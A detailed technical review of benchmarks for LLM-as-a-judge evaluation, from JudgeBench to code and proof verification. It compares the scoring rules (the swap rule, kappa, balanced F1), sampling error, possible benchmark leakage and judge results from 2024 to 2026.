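| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.94% | 31.13% | 62.5% | 63.06% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 52.97% | 28.05% | 67.0% | 67.08% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 54.68% | 20.65% | 65.0% | 65.81% |
| JudgePanel (14B) | 67.98% | 17.39% | 76.7% | 74.45% |

The formula comes within a percentage point for the first three judges and within about two for JudgePanel. Unusable replies may explain the differences, since Qian and colleagues calculate accuracy only from replies from which they could extract a verdict. The scoring rule can also change the ranking. In the table, DeepSeek-R1-70B is slightly ahead of Skywork's judge in ordinary accuracy but slightly behind it in the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, because its verdicts in the two orders contradict each other more often.

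Which figure matters depends on how someone will use the judge. If a program shows the judge each pair once, in random order, single-order accuracy matters. If it shows each pair in both orders and sets aside contradictory verdicts, the accuracy of the consistent verdicts matters more. Skywork's 70B judge gives consistent verdicts on 82% of the pairs, with 70.3% accuracy, and leaves the other 18% undecided.

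### Comparing judges with reward models

The order of the answers doesn't affect a reward model, so its score and its 50% chance level are the same under single-order scoring and the swap rule.

Tan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned reward models generally beat model judges on JudgeBench. The best reward model they tested, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 64.29%, compared with 57.43% for Skywork's 70B judge. But only the judge can lose points for giving contradictory verdicts when the two answers are swapped. When each pair is scored in only one order, the judge gets 66.6%, slightly more than the reward model, though the difference is too small to matter on 350 pairs.

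Two smaller Skywork models, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, show the same pattern. Under the swap rule, the reward model scored 62.29% and the judge 53.43%. The judge's single-order accuracy, however, is 62.9%, slightly above the reward model's score. On this evidence, the reward model's advantage is that it doesn't depend on order, and it is no better at recognising the correct answer in a single showing. This is still useful in practice, because a user gets a stable verdict without running every pair twice.

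### "Just slightly better than random guessing"

Tan and colleagues describe many strong models, including GPT-4o, as performing "just slightly better than random guessing". GPT-4o scored 50.86% with the plain prompt and 56.57% with the Arena-Hard prompt. Flipping a coin at each showing would score 25%, about half of what GPT-4o scored, so the description is wrong if that is what random guessing means.

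The description holds if guessing means picking one answer in each pair for no good reason and keeping that choice when the order is swapped. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o gave a correct verdict that survived the swap on about half the pairs. A judge with a stable but irrelevant preference would have done as well. GPT-4o's score is therefore too low to prove that it recognises correct answers, but doesn't rule this out.

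Settling the question requires knowing how often GPT-4o contradicted itself, but Tan and colleagues report contradictions only for fine-tuned judges. In later tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the correct answer 66.7% of the time in single-order scoring, where chance is 50%. Its verdicts therefore do carry information about correctness, though a third were wrong.

GPT-4o-mini's scores provide a rough check on whether the two sets of results agree. Norman and colleagues report a single-order accuracy of 67.6% and a flip rate of 38%, which the formula converts to a swap-rule score of 48.6%. Tan and colleagues measured 50%. The match is partly luck, because the two teams used different prompts and ties may make the calculation less accurate. It still suggests that much of the apparent improvement in these older models comes from the change in scoring.

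### Cohen's kappa

Some studies correct for chance by reporting Cohen's kappa instead of a percentage. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement between the judge and the labels, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge picks A or B and how often each appears in the labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, with the correct answer first in 50 pairs and second in the other 50. The judge picks the first answer 60 times and the second 40 times, and it is right 70 times, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.7. If its picks were unrelated to which answer was correct, it would correctly pick the first answer with probability 0.5 × 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5 × 0.4, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.5. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4.

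Kappa is most useful when the correct answer appears in one position more often than the other. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge that gave the same verdict on every item and scored 58.1%, because that verdict was correct for 58.1% of the items. The agreement expected by chance is also 58.1%, so the judge's kappa is zero.

An extreme imbalance makes kappa useless, however. Norman and colleagues found that the standard program for loading RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair. The label is then always A, and both p_o and p_e equal the share of times the judge picks A, so every judge gets a kappa of zero, no matter how good it is. When the researchers shuffled the answers, kappa for the same benchmark ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

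Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main measure of a judge, arguing that raw agreement overstates its ability. This is good advice for data with ties or uneven labels, but it matters less for objective pairs in which the correct answer comes first half the time. If the judge never ties on such pairs, chance agreement (p_e) is always 0.5 and kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1. Skywork's 70B judge, with a single-order accuracy of 66.6%, has a kappa of 0.33. The two numbers give the same information, and neither measures how often the judge contradicts itself.

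The published kappas can also be hard to reconcile with the accuracies beside them. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues report a higher accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Two judges this accurate, scored against the same labels, should rank in the same order on both measures. The order may reverse because the two measures treat ties differently. Until the cause is clear, small differences between leading judges on either measure deserve little weight.

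### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have chosen, and another selection would give a somewhat different score. For a score p on n pairs, the usual 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With the Arena-Hard prompt, GPT-4o judged 198 of 350 pairs correctly, or 56.57%. The formula gives a margin of 5.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 51% to 62%. Its lower end is just above 50%, the highest score a judge with no information could expect. The interval for the plain prompt runs from about 46% to 56%, which includes 50%.

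Scores for single categories are much less certain. GPT-4o's 59.52% on the 42 coding pairs has a margin of about 15 points either way (about 45% to 74%), and one pair changes the score by 2.4 points. The margin on the 154 knowledge pairs is about 8 points, so the shifts of up to 4.3 points that Tan and colleagues saw when they enlarged that category are unsurprising.

The two verdicts on each pair tend to be right or wrong together because they concern the same question and answers, so showing each pair twice doesn't double the sample. Skywork's 70B judge gave 700 verdicts on 350 pairs. The margin of error for its single-order accuracy is 4.4 points when calculated from the pairs, which is a better figure than the 3.5 points that come from treating all 700 verdicts as independent.

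An interval helps only if the tester compares it with the right chance level. *CLM-as-a-Judge* reports a score of 47.5% on JudgeBench, with an interval from 42.6% to 51.8%, for a judge that compares numerical representations of texts instead of writing out a verdict. The paper concludes that the test could detect no signal, since the interval includes 50%. That conclusion is sound if the judge's preferences don't depend on the order of the answers. For a judge that contradicts itself on many pairs, a score of 47.5% under the swap rule could be well above chance.

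Comparing two judges on the same pairs requires a different calculation, because they find many of the same pairs easy or hard. The calculation depends on how many pairs exactly one of them gets right. GPT-4o got 20 more pairs right with the Arena-Hard prompt than with the plain one. If it got 60 pairs right with only one of the two prompts, chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than about 15, so a difference of 20 would be convincing. If there were 120 such pairs, chance could produce a difference of about 21, so 20 would not be convincing. Tan and colleagues report only the totals, so it is unclear whether the Arena-Hard prompt is actually better.

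## JudgeBench results from 2024 to 2026

The first JudgeBench scores are now mostly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models. Tan and colleagues tested most of these models in 2024 and later added OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1, both released in January 2025. Each score is the percentage of the 350 GPT-4o pairs that the judge got right under the swap rule. Every judge except the one in the first row used the Arena-Hard prompt.

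| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.16 | 47.96 | 66.07 | 61.90 | 50.86 |
| GPT-4o | 50.65 | 54.08 | 75.00 | 59.52 | 56.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.35 | 42.86 | 64.29 | 26.19 | 47.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.34 | 66.33 | 66.07 | 64.29 | 64.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.09 | 82.65 | 80.36 | 92.86 | 73.14 |
| o1-preview | 66.23 | 79.59 | 85.71 | 85.71 | 75.43 |
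| o3-mini (high) | 67.53 | 89.80 | 87.50 | 100.00 | 80.86 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The "high" setting makes o3-mini reason longest. All three beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ordinary models, by 9 to 17 points. Among ordinary models, size helped. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 40.86% with 8 billion parameters, 52.29% with 70 billion and 56.86% with 405 billion.

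### Where the early gains came from

The overall scores don't show how much accuracy varied by subject. GPT-4o was strong in maths but got only about half the knowledge pairs right. Of the 42 coding pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro got only 11 right, about what coin flips would give, and o3-mini got all 42.

Judges improved least on knowledge pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini judged 58 more pairs correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with gains of 23 in reasoning, 15 in coding, 12 in maths and only 8 in knowledge, although knowledge pairs make up 44% of the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than Claude on knowledge but beat it by 29 points in coding.

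One likely reason is that a judge can check a calculation or a program by working through it, but it cannot work out which muscle moves the jaw to the right if it never learned the anatomy. Errors in the answer key of MMLU-Pro, the source of all the knowledge pairs, may also lower the scores.

### Twenty-one judges in the spring of 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from ten providers in March and April 2026 and published the results in June. The oldest judge was Mixtral 8x22B (April 2024) and the newest was MiniMax M2.7 (March 2026). Each judge assessed 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, the 350 JudgeBench pairs and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. Including repeated runs, the judges gave about 541,000 verdicts.

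The accuracy figures and kappas come from runs in which a judge saw each pair once. To measure flip rates, the researchers ran 17 of the judges again on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, showing them every pair in both orders three to five times. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench kappa | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.841 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
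| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 0.782 | 0.041 | 0.085 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 85.4% | 0.687 | 0.052 | 0.115 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 0.325 | 0.127 | 0.380 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.309 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.283 | 0.077 | 0.253 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 0.289 | 0.189 | 0.367 |

Price doesn't predict these scores well. GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o-mini, though both cost $0.15 per million input tokens. It also scored higher than GPT-5.4, which cost nearly 17 times as much.

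Most judges changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, which is easier. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38.0% of JudgeBench pairs, and the average for the 17 judges rose from 9.9% to 17.3%. This makes sense if the position of the answers mainly affects the verdict when a judge can't tell which answer is better.

By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were more consistent on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench when the two answers were swapped. Many MT-Bench pairs are a matter of taste, so even a very capable judge may have no firm reason to choose one answer. When one answer is objectively correct, a judge that can solve the problem has a firm reason to choose it in either order.

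### Why MT-Bench hides the differences

On MT-Bench, the kappas of all 21 judges lie between 0.376 and 0.511. On JudgeBench they run from 0.271 to 0.875, a range about four and a half times as wide. The width of the range on RewardBench is between these two, and the top seven judges there score almost the same.

A preference test can miss much of the progress in OpenAI's main models. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but was 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. MT-Bench labels are human votes, and people often disagree about which answer is better, so a judge can't raise its kappa much by being right more often.

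Judges' rankings differ greatly between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 moves from seventeenth to fifth. Choosing a judge by its MT-Bench rank could therefore mean choosing one of the worst for hard questions, so the validation protocol that Norman and colleagues propose requires at least two kinds of benchmark.

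### Errors in the paper

Norman and colleagues make some mistakes about JudgeBench that call for caution in using their paper. They describe the benchmark as covering mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, but it contains no creative writing. Their bibliography also lists the wrong co-authors for it.

Some of their claims don't match their tables. They had predicted that flip rates would rise by at least half from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, and they report that this happened for seven of sixteen judges. Their table lists seventeen judges, ten of which meet the threshold. They also place Claude Opus 4.6 in the top three on all three benchmarks, but it is fourth on RewardBench.

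Gemini's 96.4% accuracy cannot be a share of all 350 pairs, because 337 correct verdicts would give 96.3% and 338 would give 96.6%. Norman and colleagues must have left some pairs out of the calculation, most likely those where the judge called a tie or gave no usable verdict.

This would also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher accuracy than Claude Opus 4.6 but a lower kappa. If undecided pairs count against the judge in kappa, and the labels split evenly between A and B, Gemini's two figures fit about 321 correct verdicts out of 333, with 17 pairs undecided. Claude's fit about 328 out of 343, with 7 undecided. Gemini would then have been right on about 92% of all 350 pairs and Claude on about 94%. These counts are a reconstruction, but they suggest that Gemini's lead comes from leaving undecided pairs out of the accuracy calculation.

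The results agree reasonably well with other tests, so the misdescription of JudgeBench probably affects only the text. Qian and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on the GPT-4o and Claude pairs together and found 63% accuracy, with contradictions on 31% of pairs. Norman and colleagues report 66% accuracy and contradictions on 25% of pairs for the same model on the GPT-4o pairs alone.

### Why the two sets of scores don't form one series

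GPT-4o's score rose from 50.86% in 2024 to 66.7% in the 2026 study, largely because Norman and colleagues counted single verdicts and didn't apply the swap rule. Comparing GPT-4o's 2024 score with Gemini's 96.4% from 2026 therefore overstates how much accuracy improved.

The prompts differed too. Norman and colleagues used one template for all their judges, whereas most of the original scores come from the Arena-Hard prompt.

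The 2026 scores probably understate what several of the models can do, because the study restricted their reasoning, and more reasoning generally helps a judge on these pairs. The high scores of early 2025 came from models that reasoned at length. For the 2026 study, the researchers turned off built-in reasoning in GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and several others, left it off in the Claude models, where it is off by default, and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 tokens of it. They did this to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from using up the space for the verdict. GPT-oss 120B and MiniMax M2.7 ran without such limits, so GPT-5.4's lower score doesn't show that it is the weaker judge when all three can reason.

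For judges with a known flip rate, subtracting half that rate from the accuracy gives a rough conversion. Some judges have a range because the result depends on whether undecided pairs count as failures.

| Judge | Estimated score under the swap rule |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93–95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91–95% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 75–76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49–54% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 46% |

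The estimate for Llama 3.3 70B is close to the 52.29% that Tan and colleagues measured for its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, so the conversion seems to work. On this scale, the best score rose from 81% in early 2025 to above 90% in the spring of 2026. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from 2025, would still have scored below GPT-4o in the original table.

### Newer models and a second large test

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested another 21 judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They wanted to know why judges disagree when neither answer is objectively wrong, but JudgeBench was one of their 17 sources of pairs. They used 617 JudgeBench pairs, nearly the total for the GPT-4o and Claude sets combined, and report accuracy on 154 of them. Each judge saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would score 50%. Unusable replies counted as errors. The margin of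 error is about 4 points for the best judges and 8 for the worst.

| Judge | Parameters | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 90.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 88.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30 billion | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 71.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 66.9% |
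| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 48.1% |

The scores average 73.2% and span about 45 points, compared with 32 in the study by Norman and colleagues. Model size matters much less than it did among the Llama models of 2024. Qwen3.5-4B beat Llama 4 Maverick, which is a hundred times larger, by 14 points. The Qwen models with fewer than 4 billion parameters do badly. The 2-billion version scored 56.5%, and the smallest was indistinguishable from guessing.

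Kimi K3, Meta's Muse Glimmer and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra all came out after June 2026, and none clearly beats the best results from the spring. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra agreed with 326 of the 350 labels (93%). There may be little room for higher agreement, because the human auditors found no clear winner on most of the pairs where GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label.

Some recent judges do much worse because of their design. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested four fast judges that return a decision without writing out any reasoning. They scored between 81.1% and 84.6% on the GPT-4o pairs, averaged over both answer orders. The judge in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) scored at chance level, and extra training raised its score by only about 6 points.

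### Are the judges really better?

Norman and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 the same pairs and prompt. Accuracy rose from 66.7% with GPT-4o to 75.1% with GPT-4.1 and 81.2% with GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 had its reasoning switched off. Differences in scoring can't explain these gains, because they come from a single study.

Google's Gemma models provide a similar comparison between models of nearly the same size. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B scored 66.9% on JudgeBench and Gemma 4 31B scored 88.3%. Accuracy also rose on PPE Best-of-K, another set with labels based on correctness, from 56.8% to 79.6%. But agreement with human votes from MT-Bench fell from 73.6% to 63.0%, so the newer model's improvement on correctness did not extend to predicting which answer people preferred.

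These comparisons don't show why the newer models pick more correct answers. The models may follow the reasoning better or have memorized the questions. The mistakes in the wrong answers may also now be easy for them to spot.

### Could the questions have leaked?

Leaked answer keys are a poor explanation for the gains on JudgeBench up to early 2025. Any model trained after the benchmark came out in October 2024 may have seen the keys, but memorising them should help most with knowledge pairs, where the judge needs to recall a fact. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, accuracy improved less on knowledge pairs than on any other subject.

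The later gains are harder to separate from leakage. Norman and colleagues don't break their scores down by subject, but some of the improvement must have been on knowledge questions. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on about 22 pairs. Even if all of them were knowledge pairs, it got about 86% of that category right, compared with 68% for o3-mini under the stricter rule. A model could have made this gain by learning more anatomy and law, or by memorising MMLU-Pro.

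Possible exposure to the questions clearly isn't enough to guarantee a high score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model with 1.7 trillion parameters, had the opportunity and capacity to memorise them, yet it scored only 71.4%. Its developers may have filtered the benchmark out of the training data, though, and other developers may not have.

The best evidence against wholesale memorisation of the answer keys is that GPT-6 Astra disagreed mainly with labels that the human auditors also declined to support. A judge that had memorised the labels would have reproduced the doubtful ones too. The model could still have seen some of the questions.

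No such evidence exists yet for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let others check whether these two judges also agree with the labels that the auditors overturned or found unclear. Until someone does that check, leakage remains a possible reason for some of the difference between a score in the high eighties and one in the mid-nineties.

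### The age of the wrong answers

A model that can easily answer the underlying questions may spot the mistakes GPT-4o made in 2024 but still miss those of a model as capable as itself. JudgeBench scores would then rise with each generation even if judges were getting no better at assessing models released at the same time as them.

A judge's score depends on which model wrote the answer pairs. Tan and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge on pairs written by GPT-4o but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's.

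The same difference persists in 2026. The four fast judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* scored between 73.7% and 78.3% on Claude's pairs, about seven points lower than on GPT-4o's. The mix of subjects explains some of that drop, because knowledge pairs make up 57% of Claude's set and 44% of GPT-4o's. If o3-mini kept its score in each subject but were tested on Claude's mix, its overall score would fall from 81% to 78%. If the mix lowered the four fast judges' scores by a similar amount, the remaining drop of roughly four points would come from Claude's answers being harder to judge.

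GPT-4o's mistakes therefore seem easier to catch, but not by enough to explain the whole rise. Kimi K3 made only 10 errors on its 154 pairs. If the two sets are represented in proportion, about 67 of those pairs should be Claude's. Even if all 10 errors fell on Claude's pairs, Kimi K3 was right on about 85% of them. In 2024, the highest score among the judges that Tan and colleagues tested on Claude's pairs was GPT-4o's 53.9%, and the swap rule accounts for only part of that gap.

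Better judging has the strongest support of the three explanations, because the improvement appears between models of similar size and on a second set of correctness labels. The age of the wrong answers probably adds a few points. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a 2024 model, so neither set shows how well a 2026 judge detects mistakes in answers written by a 2026 model. The 19-point fall when Claude judged its own answers suggests that a 2026 judge could do far worse on such answers than on the original pairs.

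Testing this requires building new pairs with a current model, and the old questions may no longer be hard enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to fewer MMLU-Pro questions than GPT-4o did. A stronger model would probably give mixed answers to even fewer, leaving too few usable pairs unless the testers start with harder problems.

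## Results on proofs and competition code

Pairs written by stronger models than GPT-4o are harder to judge. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on JudgeBench's coding pairs but averaged only 82% on their new ones. Scores for judging whether a single program or proof is correct can't be compared with JudgeBench scores, because the chance level differs and usually the measure does too.

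### Harder pairs of programs

CodeJudgeBench has 5,352 pairs of answers, built from 1,055 competition problems. The judge chooses between two programs in 2,103 pairs, between two repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and between two test cases in 840. Each test case gives an input and its supposed output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the answers. The labels for programs and repairs come from unit tests, and those for test cases come from known outputs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could not declare a tie. Jiang and colleagues averaged the results from the two orders, so guessing scores 50%.

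| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Test cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 56.0 |

The median score of the 26 judges was about 66%, and nine scored below 60%. Reasoning models did best. Even Qwen3-8B beat Skywork's judge, which is almost nine times as large and was trained specifically for judging.

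Judges found it harder to catch mistakes by stronger models. Twelve judges averaged 79% accuracy on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on Claude's programs and 73% on its own. Harder problems may explain part of the drop, since the problems that a strong model sometimes gets wrong are probably harder.

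Jiang and colleagues also sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard by how many leading judges got them right. Low scores on the hard pairs therefore result partly from the sorting. One judge picked the correct program in only 37% of the hard pairs, but this doesn't show that it generally picks faulty programs over correct ones.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. The conference version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that judges are sensitive to variable names and misleading comments. Neither affects what a program does, so judges seem to rely partly on how the programmer describes it.

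Judges depend even more on appearance when they compare formal proofs, which are written in a language that a computer can check. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), the fine-tuned judge CompassJudger-14B scored 100% when the wrong proof had Python code inserted into it and 2% when the wrong proof was merely verbose. The 2% could reflect a preference for long proofs or verdicts that change with the order in which the proofs are shown, but a judge that followed the logic would not show such a gap. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more evenly, between 46% and 72% depending on the type of error.

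### Choosing the better answer and checking a single one

When exactly one of two answers is right, a judge that finds a mistake in one can pick the other without checking it, and it can look for the mistake where the two answers diverge. A judge given a single answer has to check all of it and then decide how much doubt justifies rejecting it.

A standard model from the psychology of perception gives a sense of the difference. Suppose each answer leaves the judge with an impression of how correct it is. Impressions vary from answer to answer, but on average they are d standard deviations higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Then

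chance of choosing the correct answer from a pair = Φ(d/√2)

chance of judging a single answer correctly = Φ(d/2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If d is 2, the judge picks the correct answer in 92% of pairs but judges only 84% of single answers correctly, although its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones is the same in both cases.

Judging answers one at a time requires a cutoff, unlike choosing from a pair. The 84% also assumes that the judge uses the best cutoff, halfway between its average impressions of correct and incorrect answers. If the cutoff is as low as its average impression of an incorrect answer, the judge accepts 98% of correct answers and half of the incorrect ones.

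CodeJudgeBench tested judges both on scoring programs separately and on comparing them directly. When judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, about half the pairs ended in a tie. Qwen3-14B gave the correct program the higher score in 45.5% of pairs, the faulty one in 7.6%, and the same score to both in 46.9%. Breaking those ties at random would bring its accuracy to 69%, against 72% when it compared the programs directly. For QwQ-32B the gap is wider, at 69% against 77%, so ties explain only part of the accuracy lost by scoring programs separately.

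Whether a judge compares answers in pairs or checks them one at a time matters most when every answer may be wrong. A pairwise judge that cannot call a tie must pick a winner even when both answers are wrong. Checking answers one at a time can show that none is correct, but the more wrong answers there are, the more likely the judge is to accept one. If a judge rejects 80% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, it will reject all of eight wrong answers only 17% of the time.

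### Finding an input that breaks a program

One way to test whether a judge has found a mistake is to require evidence of it. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with UOJ-Bench, which takes its material from the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese website that tests solutions to competition problems. Users can submit a "hack", an input designed to break a program that has passed every test. The site checks that the input is legal, runs both the program and a reference solution on it, and compares their outputs.

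The harder part of the benchmark has 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests before a user found an input that broke them. The easier part has 479 programs that fail the standard tests. A model receives the problem and the faulty program, and must write a script that produces an input that breaks it. The website checks whether the input works, so a model gets no credit for just guessing that the program is incorrect. A random input may break a few weak programs, but the success rate by chance should be close to zero.

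Given one attempt, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, broke 61% of the easier programs and 44% of the harder ones. On the harder programs, the median for the eight models was about 27%, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke 9%.

More attempts helped a great deal. Xu and colleagues gave Gemini up to 100 attempts at each of 100 harder programs, and it broke 93 of them. If every attempt had succeeded independently with a probability of 44%, eight attempts would have broken 99% of the programs, so some programs are much harder to break than others. Xu and colleagues found that the programs Gemini failed to break mostly either used randomness or had subtle errors that show up only on very specific inputs.

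Running the open model GPT-oss 120B up to 20,000 times costs about $1 per problem. UOJ receives roughly 100,000 programs a year, so checking them all this way would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for ordinary testing.

The same method can also expose errors in the labels. Xu and colleagues collected 5,060 programs that still passed every known test. Given many attempts, GPT-oss 120B found failures in more than 10% of them. The rate across all problems is probably lower, because the sample favored problems where users had already found many hacks. CodeJudgeBench's labels for programs are also based on tests, so they may contain similar errors.

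Newer models do much better in one attempt. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same programs on their own copy of the UOJ system. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of the harder ones, and the best model broke 77%. Both teams measured GPT-oss 120B at about 20%, so the two sets of results seem comparable.

### Why a test needs correct answers too

UOJ-Bench's hacking sets contain only faulty programs, so Deng and colleagues point out that a judge could get every verdict right by rejecting everything, without finding a single breaking input. They therefore built USACO-Judge from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad, with 900 programs by five language models and five human programmers. It has one accepted program for every two rejected ones. The official tests set the labels, except that a valid breaking input overrides an "accepted" label. A judge that rejects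 everything scores about 67%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The table shows results for the harder part of each benchmark, with one attempt per program and no tools.

| Judge | UOJ: faulty programs rejected | UOJ: faulty programs broken | USACO-Judge: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | about 67% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.6% | 10.9% | 64.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 77.1% | 20.1% | 66.9% |
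| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75.5% | 38.9% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.7% | 67.1% | 82.4% |

Qwen3.6-35B has the best result in the first column and the worst in the other two. It rejected most faulty programs but could rarely show what was wrong with them. When correct programs were included, it did slightly worse than a judge that rejects everything. The best of the nine models tested without tools scored 90.8% on the harder part of USACO-Judge, and the median was 74.2%.

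GPT-oss 120B scored 66.9% on its verdicts, no better than rejecting every program, but it produced working counterexamples for 37% of the faulty programs in the same set. A verdict score can therefore miss some of a model's skill.

### Balanced F1

Studies of proofs mostly use a measure that constant acceptance or rejection cannot inflate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

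balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, is closer to the lower rate than an ordinary average is. A judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 40% of incorrect ones has an ordinary average of 67.5% but a balanced F1 of 56.3%.

A judge that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones accepts both at the same rate. If that rate is a, its balanced F1 is 2a(1 − a), which is 50% for coin flips, 18% for a judge that accepts nine answers in ten, and zero for one that accepts everything. As with the swap rule, a score below 50% doesn't prove that a judge can't tell the answers apart, because a useful but very lenient judge can also score that low.

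### Errors in olympiad solutions

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, which contain 1,860 steps in total. Most of the problems are open-ended, typically requiring a proof, so a judge can't succeed just by knowing the final answer.

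Human experts, most with graduate training in mathematics, labelled every step, and reviewers checked the labels in three rounds. The work took more than 500 hours. A step failed if it was wrong, lacked enough support or depended on an earlier mistake, and one failed step made the whole solution incorrect. Only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions passed.

Pandit and colleagues gave 29 judges three tasks: to mark every step, to decide whether the whole solution is correct (which follows from the marks), and to name the first step with an error. All scores in the table are balanced F1.

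| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Median of 29 judges | 53.1 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

Weak judges accepted almost every step. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected about 10% of the incorrect ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly as many of the correct steps and rejected about 44% of the incorrect ones.

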